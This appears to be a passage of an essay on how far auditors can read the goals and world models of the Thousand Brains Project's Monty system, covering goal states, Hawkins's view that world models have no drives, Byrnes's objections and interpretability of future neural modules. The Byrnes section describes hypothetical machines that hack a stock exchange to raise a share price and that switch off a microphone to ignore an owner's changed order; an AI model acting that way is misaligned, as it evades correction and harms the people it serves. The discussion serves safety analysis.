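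The rule searches only the leading object's points, so it can't send the sensor to a mug's handle while the leading object is a plain cup. It also compares only locations, so for two soup cans of the same size with different labels, all the distances are close to zero and the choice of point depends on small chance differences in how Monty sampled each can. An auditor who expected the sensor to move to the most informative point would find some of these movements puzzling.

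Leadholm and colleagues measured a small benefit, with accuracy rising from 95.6 to 96.4 per cent and the median number of steps falling from 30 to 28. If each of the 77 objects appeared in five new orientations, as in most of their tests, correct answers rose from 368 to 371 out of 385. Three more correct answers are too few to show that the policy improves accuracy. The finger-like sensor was already doing very well by following curves, which left little room for improvement. The researchers expect deliberate movements to matter more in harder tasks, which is plausible, but these figures don't test it.

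### What a goal state leaves out

An auditor can read the sender, the target pose and the confidence from a goal state. The pose is in the body-centred frame that all the modules share, so the auditor has to convert it with the sender's best hypothesis to learn that the target is the rim of a spoon. Clay and colleagues list no message field for why a module set the goal, or for a larger goal that it serves.

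For now, an auditor can usually fill the first gap. The detailed log holds the module's hypotheses at that step, so the auditor can reapply the rule to the two leading objects, then to the two leading orientations, and see which comparison gives the same target. If comparing the spoon with the fork gives the rim, the movement was meant to tell them apart. Few AI systems let anyone recover the purpose of a single movement so exactly. The method works here because the policy has only these two uses.

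Whoever sets up a run decides whether the system will learn objects or recognise them, and chooses the policies to suit, so the larger goal isn't in the learning modules. The Thousand Brains Project's *Implement Switching Between Learning and Inference-Focused Policies* says that Monty can't yet switch flexibly between the two, and suggests that learning modules could guide the switch. Until they do, an auditor can read the overall purpose from the experiment's settings. The auditor also needs the code to explain movements that no goal state requested, such as following the edge of a mug.

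### Making coffee with many modules

The developers want Monty to carry out tasks with many steps, and their standard example is making coffee. In the forum thread *Modelling goal-defined behavior through model-based policy recursion*, a member of the project team describes how modules with different knowledge could each handle part of the job. One might cover planning a day, and others the layout of the kitchen, coffee machines or power buttons, and the system would use each when needed. The team doesn't expect any single part of the brain to hold all such plans, so every learning module has its own goal-state generator.

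Suppose the planning module sets the goal of having coffee. The kitchen module turns this into the goal of being at the counter, the coffee-machine module into having the machine on, and the button module into a finger pressing the button. Someone who intercepted only the last message would see a target pose for a finger, which would also fit a plan to switch the machine off or a test of whether the object is a coffee machine or a toaster.

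To find out which it was, the auditor would have to trace the chain of goals upwards. With no field for a parent goal, the auditor could rely only on the timing and the senders, which would become ambiguous as soon as two plans ran at the same time. Developers could remove much of the difficulty by numbering each goal and requiring every subgoal to include the number of the goal above it. That would record which goal led to which, but not whether a subgoal was a sensible way to reach the goal above it.

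The chain also needs a starting point, and in their version of the coffee example Clay and colleagues use an "innate requirement", a need that designers build in and the system doesn't learn. They also plan to use reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour to obtain more of a numerical reward. This could make an audit considerably harder, because a policy learned from rewards might be only a set of numbers that happened to work, whereas a programmer can point to the line of code that sends a sensor to the spoon's rim.

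Little of this existed in September 2025, when Leadholm and colleagues released their preprint. They had built goal states and the hypothesis-testing policy and tested them in simulation. They left reinforcement learning to future research and had not yet considered how to coordinate actions that change the world, such as pressing a button. Monty's goals at that point were about where to look or touch next.

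The researchers see an advantage in Monty learning about objects before it has a goal. They compare it to the psychologist Edward Tolman's rats, which learned the layout of a maze without any reward and could use that knowledge later. Monty can likewise learn the shape of a spoon before it has any use for spoons. The comparison also shows the limit of reading a model, because someone with a perfect copy of a rat's map of the maze would not know whether the rat was hungry.

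### Hawkins's case that a world model has no drives

In *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins argues that this separation keeps intelligent machines from developing harmful aims of their own. He compares the neocortex's learned model of the world to a map, which can show how to get somewhere and what lies on the way but "has no motivations on its own".

He argues that people's drives come from older parts of the brain. In his example, the old brain signals hunger and the neocortex produces two routes to food, one along a river and one across a field where tigers live. The neocortex attaches no value to either. The older areas link tigers with danger, trigger the bodily signs of fear and release chemicals that in effect make the neocortex drop the field route.

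Hawkins says that machines need goals, since nobody would want construction robots sent to Mars to lie in the sun charging their batteries. Designers would have to build these goals in, in addition to safety measures comparable to a car that brakes for an obstacle even when the driver is pressing the accelerator. He accepts that people could use such machines to do great harm, but he rejects the scenario in which a machine pursues a goal ruthlessly and nobody can stop it. Such a machine would have to ignore every request after the first, which he thinks no one would design it to do, and control enough of the world's resources to defeat every attempt to stop it.

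He also responds to a common comparison between humans facing intelligent machines and peoples destroyed by better-armed invaders. Superior technology helped the invaders, he writes, but they were driven by greed and a desire for fame and dominance, which he attributes to the old brain. He argues that a machine would have such drives only if someone put them there.

Much of this accurately describes today's Monty. Nothing in a graph of a mug makes the system seek out mugs or avoid them. Two robots, one built to wash mugs and the other to smash them, could hold identical models of a kitchen, and an auditor who compared every point in memory would find no difference.

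### Why a system that acts needs motivation from somewhere

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, accepts much of Hawkins's account of the neocortex, including the claim that goals are separate from intelligence. But he objects that this separation doesn't settle which goals a machine will have. If the world model supplies no motives, a machine that acts must get them from another component, and someone has to decide what that component contains.

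In Byrnes's account, the world model proposes plans and a component he calls the judge scores them. He expects the judge to be fairly simple code, because a judge that understood the world would need motives of its own. But such a simple judge can't work out that a Mars robot needs lubricant for a gear in a machine that makes oxygen for the colony. It has to pass value backwards from the colony to the oxygen machine, then to the gear and the lubricant. It does this by storing a value for each pattern of activity in the world model, without understanding what the patterns mean.

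The goals can then go wrong in two ways. The scoring rule may not match what the designers wanted, as when a company tells a machine to raise the company's share price and the machine finds that hacking the stock exchange works best. Or the stored values may drift away from the rule, so that the machine pursues a result that the rule would score badly. Byrnes cites Hawkins as an example of this split, because Hawkins's book encourages people to let the neocortex overrule the old brain.

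Byrnes also argues that a machine could ignore later requests without anyone designing it to. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot's model predicts that its owner is about to ask for tea instead, and that the coffee will then never arrive. The judge still scores plans by whether they deliver coffee, so a plan to switch off the microphone scores better than a plan to keep listening. The robot would ignore its owner because of the goal its designers gave it and its accurate model of the world.

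A better goal, such as fetching coffee unless told otherwise, would avoid this particular failure. Byrnes agrees that designers should aim for a goal like this, but thinks nobody yet knows how to install one precisely in a system that learns. The same difficulty could arise in the machines Hawkins describes, since he allows that their goals could be learned as well as fixed. If designers build in only a way of learning goals, nobody can tell from the design what the goals will be.

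Others have questioned where the world model ends and motivation begins. One reader of Byrnes's argument expected the judge to be a trained neural network that recognises good and bad patterns, which would give an auditor a second network to interpret. Another, who had studied neuroscience, doubted that engineers could safely copy the neocortex without the regions around it, because it works in tight loops with deeper structures that help to select thoughts as well as movements. Byrnes suspects that a world model with no motivation would struggle with hard problems, because without rewards it could not learn which lines of thought are worth pursuing.

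Monty fits neither picture neatly. Its modules are the counterpart of the neocortex, and they do produce goals, but only as means to an end that people chose. The goal of visiting the rim of the spoon followed from the task of recognising the object and from what the module had stored about spoons and forks, without anyone entering it as an instruction. Switching off the microphone followed from fetching coffee in much the same way, but a sensor in front of a spoon can do no harm, and the rule behind its movement can be written in one line.

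Byrnes's objection therefore applies much more strongly to the planned Monty than to the 2025 version, where it has little force. An auditor of a coffee-making Monty would have to read the built-in requirement, any values learned from rewards, and the chain of goals leading from these to pressing the button. Even if the requirement were perfectly legible, the auditor would still need to work out which plans score well under it. Russell's robot, for example, has a very simple goal, but its danger becomes clear only when someone asks what the robot would do if its owner changed the order.

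## Would it stay readable with neural components, abstract concepts and many more modules?

An auditor can read Monty's model of a mug because the designers chose explicit graphs. But the Thousand Brains Project's *Short-Term Goals* says that "more powerful, albeit more inscrutable neural components" may replace the graphs and other simplified parts. Clay and colleagues plan to avoid such components until they prove necessary.

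### No date for neural components

The plan seems to have become more tentative. A reader in the forum thread for the Thousand Brains Project's recorded talk *Proposal for a Roadmap to Machine Intelligence* (2021) quoted what looks like an earlier version of the warning, with "will" instead of "may".

Hawkins's goals for 2026, in the Thousand Brains Project's *2026 and Beyond* (2025), are to expand the community, build a platform and add capabilities. The project's *Learning Module Improvements* lists 21 changes, none of which introduces SDRs or simulated neurons. Of these changes, using fewer points in models would make an auditor's work easier, but adding an object's state to its model would give the auditor more to check.

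People outside the team might build the first neural modules. The Thousand Brains Project's *Project Roadmap* invites anyone to contribute to unfinished tasks, and Clay has told forum members that a learning module could use Hebbian learning, or HTM-style learning with grid cells, as long as it follows the CMP. In the thread *Parallel Research Paths?*, a contributor said they had started the scaffold of an SDR-based module. Niels Leadholm suggested starting from the code for the 2019 grid-cell simulations and thinking about how to represent three-dimensional space, since those simulations were two-dimensional.

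A system with both kinds of module could mislead an auditor, because their messages would look the same. One module of each kind might output a mug at the same pose with the same confidence. The auditor could plot the first module's model in a minute but would need several codebooks to read the second's.

In August 2024 Leadholm gave the Thousand Brains Project a proposal on when to add neural elements, which dealt separately with messages and reference frames. If developers put SDRs in the messages but kept the graphs, an auditor could still trace each code to its sender and draw the object it stands for. Putting grid cells in the reference frames while keeping plain object IDs would leave the messages readable but make the stored models much harder to draw.

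Even then, an auditor could recover some of the geometry, because the bump of activity in each grid-cell module moves by a fixed rule. The auditor could move the sensor a few millimetres in two directions, record how far each bump shifts, and work out every module's scale and orientation. They could then use the difference between the codes for a rim and a handle to calculate the distance and direction from one to the other, without a codebook for locations.

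Finding every stored object this way would be impractical. Ten modules with 25 positions each have about 10¹⁴ combinations, and a program that tried a million a second would need about three years. Starting from the learned connections would be quicker, because they show which location cells are linked to each feature.

### Reading a car through its tyres

Composition also makes the models harder to read, even if every module keeps its graphs. When a lower module recognises a tyre, it sends the tyre's object ID and pose to a higher module, which stores the ID as a feature at a location on the car. The car's model then has four references to "tyre" and nothing about rubber or tread. An auditor who wants those details has to open the tyre's model in the lower module.

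Composition can greatly reduce how much an auditor has to read. Suppose a bicycle has two wheels with 32 spokes each. Instead of storing the surfaces of 64 spokes in a module, the system needs only one model each of the bicycle, a wheel and a spoke, and an auditor who finds a mistake in the spoke model has to correct it only once.

References can also go wrong in ways that don't show in the model that contains them. Suppose the lower module merges its models of a tyre and a lifebuoy because both are rings. The car's model keeps the same four references, so comparing its saved file before and after the merge would show no change. If an auditor deletes the tyre model, the references to it in every car, lorry and bicycle model no longer refer to anything. To audit one object, the auditor therefore needs every model that the object's model refers to, in the version the system was using at the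 time.

With the experimental similarity codes, a reference would cover a range of objects. The Thousand Brains Project's *Encoding Object Similarity in SDRs* (2024) describes similarity as interchangeability, meaning whether the system would still recognise a scene after someone swapped one object for another. An auditor who found a reference to "tyre" would have to work out how unlike a tyre an object could be and still count as one.

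### Connections that skip levels and run downwards

The brain theory's account of composition is more complicated. *Hierarchy or Heterarchy?* (Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay, 2025), apparently an earlier version of *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0*, calls the neocortex a heterarchy, meaning that its regions form a hierarchy for some purposes but also work in parallel. The paper starts from connections that a simple chain of regions doesn't explain. Higher visual regions receive input from the eye through the thalamus as well as from lower regions, and the primary regions for sight, hearing and touch connect directly with one another.

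Suppose one column recognises a cup while a lower column, sensing the same spot, recognises a logo on the cup's side. The table lists the roles that Hawkins and his co-authors propose for the long-range connections.

| Connection | Proposed role |
|---|---|
| Lower column's layer 3 to higher column's layer 4 | Identifies the logo, without passing on the logo's model |
| Higher column's layer 6a to lower column's layers 6a and 1 | Predicts the logo and the current location on it |
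| Layer 6b of both columns to the thalamus | Gives the logo's orientation relative to the cup |
| Thalamus to each column | Supplies features and movements, so each column can recognise objects by itself |
| Layer 3 to layer 3 of other columns | Carries votes on the object |
| Layer 5a to motor areas, with a copy to the next region | Moves the sensor and gives the higher column the movement command |

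Hawkins and colleagues propose that columns learn the relationship between the logo and the cup separately at each location, because people easily learn a logo that bends in the middle or gets bigger towards one end. A flat, undistorted logo would need only a single position, orientation and scale, which takes seven numbers. If Monty stored the relationship at 50 points, it might need ten numbers for each: three for the place on the cup, three for the place on the logo, three for orientation and one for scale. The auditor would have 500 numbers to read instead of seven, but a drawing of them would show the bend.

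Two regions are enough to learn many levels, because they can work through an object two adjacent levels at a time. The higher column might first represent a dog while the lower one represents its head, and then the higher column represents the head while the lower one represents an eye. An auditor therefore can't assign a column to a fixed level, and a snapshot of one column wouldn't show whether it was treating the head as a whole or as a part.

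Any object can also be a part of any other. Hawkins and his co-authors give the example of a logo with a cup in it. If that logo is on a cup, and both cups have the same object ID, a program that follows the references could go from cup to logo to cup forever, so it would have to keep a list of the models it had already visited.

Clay and colleagues also describe skip connections and top-down connections for Monty. A skip connection bypasses a level, so a higher module can recognise the cup from its own sensor data. The auditor therefore can't assume that the logo mattered just because the lower module reported it. Support for the cup could have come from the lower module's message, direct input or votes. The auditor would have to replay the episode with every combination of these three sources on or off to learn which combinations would have been enough. That takes eight runs, and with ten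 sources it would take 1,024.

Top-down connections can make one piece of evidence look like two. Suppose a lower module has 5 points for a sticker and 4 for the logo. The higher module's leading hypothesis is the cup with the logo, and its prediction adds 2 points to the logo. The lower module now outputs the logo, which raises the score of the cup with the logo even though the sensor data favoured the sticker. An auditor who saw only the upward message would mistake it for independent support.

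As with votes, a log would have to distinguish the 4 points that came from the sensor from the 2 that came from above, and record the order of the messages. In the forum discussion of Leadholm's talk, a viewer suggested adding a counter and the sender's time to each message to make tracking easier.

Nobody knows yet how hard this tracing would be in a large system. In *Is the Thousand Brains Project creating mechanisms akin to the prefrontal cortex?*, a team member writes that the team has not yet modelled and analysed large numbers of stacked learning modules. Hawkins and his co-authors acknowledge that in the brain, a whole-object code in a primary region would be "very sparse and distributed, and therefore, difficult to interpret". They add that it would be visible only while an awake animal freely observed an object it had already learned.

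### Coordinates for debt

An auditor can compare a drawing of a cup's model with a real cup. A concept such as debt has no shape to compare with its model, and people could reasonably map it in several ways. They might plot the amount against the due date, or draw a network of who owes whom.

In Hawkins's theory, an abstract concept such as debt has a reference frame, but the theory doesn't specify what kind. In the forum thread *About reference frames*, Scott Knudstrup, a researcher on the project, says that a frame could in principle be almost any space that a system can move through, including a tree or a network.

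In *Abstract Concept in Monty*, Clay raises the possibility that abstract concepts might be more abstract features at locations in the same kinds of reference frame as physical objects, and so might not need a special kind of space. Clay notes that people find it very hard to think in more than three dimensions, describe friends as close or growing apart, and draw timelines and family trees. Clay calls the idea speculative and says the team has not implemented or tested any of its ideas about language.

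These observations are weak evidence about how the brain stores concepts, since people may draw a timeline simply because paper is flat. The grid-like signal in people who navigated a two-dimensional space of concepts is better evidence. But the experimenters designed that space and knew both its dimensions, while someone auditing a system that had learned about debt might not know how many dimensions its concept space had.

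Another participant in Knudstrup's thread, mthiboust, proposed that each column learns one small map for everything it handles instead of a separate frame for each object. In some regions, the map's axes might run from rounded to sharp shapes, or from objects to animals. The auditor would have fewer maps to interpret, but their axes would be unlabeled.

No auditor appears to have checked a learned space of this kind in a thousand-brains system, but geometry suggests some tests. One is to count the places the system can reach in a given number of steps. In a space with *d* dimensions, doubling the number of steps multiplies the count by roughly 2 to the power *d*, so

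$$d\approx\log_2\frac{N(2r)}{N(r)}$$

where *N(r)* is the number of places within *r* steps, including the starting point. The table applies this to two grids and to a tree in which every place has three neighbours.

| Space | Within 2 steps | Within 4 steps | Within 8 steps | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square grid | 13 | 41 | 145 | 1.7, then 1.8 |
| Cubic grid | 25 | 129 | 833 | 2.4, then 2.7 |
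| Tree | 10 | 46 | 766 | 2.2, then 4.1 |

With more steps, the estimates for the grids approach 2 and 3. The estimate for the tree keeps rising, because a tree of this kind has no fixed dimension. An auditor who stopped at four steps could easily mistake the tree for an ordinary space.

The auditor could also check whether the order of movements matters. On a mug, moving up and then right leads to the same place as moving right and then up. With debt, the order can matter. Someone who owes £200, repays half and then borrows £100 owes £200, but someone who borrows the £100 first and then repays half of the total owes £150. A system that gets both answers right can't be representing these steps as fixed displacements and adding them up, as Monty does with movements over a mug.

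Neither test shows what the axes mean. Suppose the auditor has 20 examples of debts and looks for a direction in the space that separates those the debtor can repay from the rest. If the examples don't line up, a flat boundary in three dimensions can produce only about 0.2 per cent of the possible ways to split them into two groups. It can produce half of them in nine dimensions and all of them in 19. With enough dimensions, the auditor could therefore find a "repayable" direction even if the system had learned nothing about repayment. A fairer test is to choose the direction using some of the examples and then predict how the system will treat new ones.

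### Would the world model be a store of unlabelled entries?

Byrnes expects the world model of a brain-like system to be very hard to read. The system would build the model from experience, as a vast store of unlabelled entries. An auditor might see that one entry often becomes active just before another, without knowing that the first stands for a loan and the second for a repayment. Byrnes already accepts much of Hawkins's account of the neocortex, so showing that a system works like the cortex would not answer his concern.

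Size also makes labelling harder. One person labelling an entry a minute for eight hours a day would need about 2,080 working days, or roughly eight years, to label a million entries. A program could do it much faster, but if it mislabelled 1 per cent, the auditor would have 10,000 wrong labels without knowing which ones they were.

People who expect brain-like systems to be easier to monitor can reply that a thousand-brains system has more structure than a bare list of entries. For Monty's graphs of household objects, that structure largely answers Byrnes's concern. It is less clear how much of the structure would remain with neural modules.

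The fixed message format would remain, since every module has to use it. An auditor reading a message can tell which numbers are the pose and which is the confidence, whereas the activity passing between layers of a typical neural network has no such layout. But if the message places object 4711 on a table, the auditor can't tell from the message alone what object 4711 is.

The viewer who suggested message counters also objected to sending long lists of numbers, because the meaning of each number depends on its position. Named fields would be easier to read, although a field called "object" could still hold 2,048 unexplained bits. The auditor would also need to know where each message went. The Thousand Brains Project's *Open Questions* still includes the question of how to route messages between modules.

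Spatial structure is a better answer to Byrnes, at least for physical objects, because an auditor can often plot an unlabelled graph and recognise what it represents. A neural module would keep some of this advantage, because an auditor could use known movements to recover distances from its location codes. For an abstract concept such as debt, the same procedure might produce an accurate map that nobody could interpret.

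Local learning helps keep an auditor's labels valid. Clay explains in the Thousand Brains Project's forum that the system doesn't use backpropagation, the method most neural networks use to adjust connections throughout the network. The auditor can therefore concentrate on the entries that have changed since the last audit. However, local learning doesn't provide the labels, and it wouldn't stop a reference to "tyre" from changing its meaning when a lower module revised its model of a tyre.

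Byrnes's forecast therefore fits a future system of neural modules with many abstract concepts much better than it fits today's Monty. If developers switch to such a system, they could ease the transition by running a graph-based module beside each neural one for a while, with both learning from the same sensor. An auditor could then use the graph of a mug to build a codebook for the neural module and check later readings against it. For an abstract concept such as debt, the developers would first have to decide what the graph should look like.
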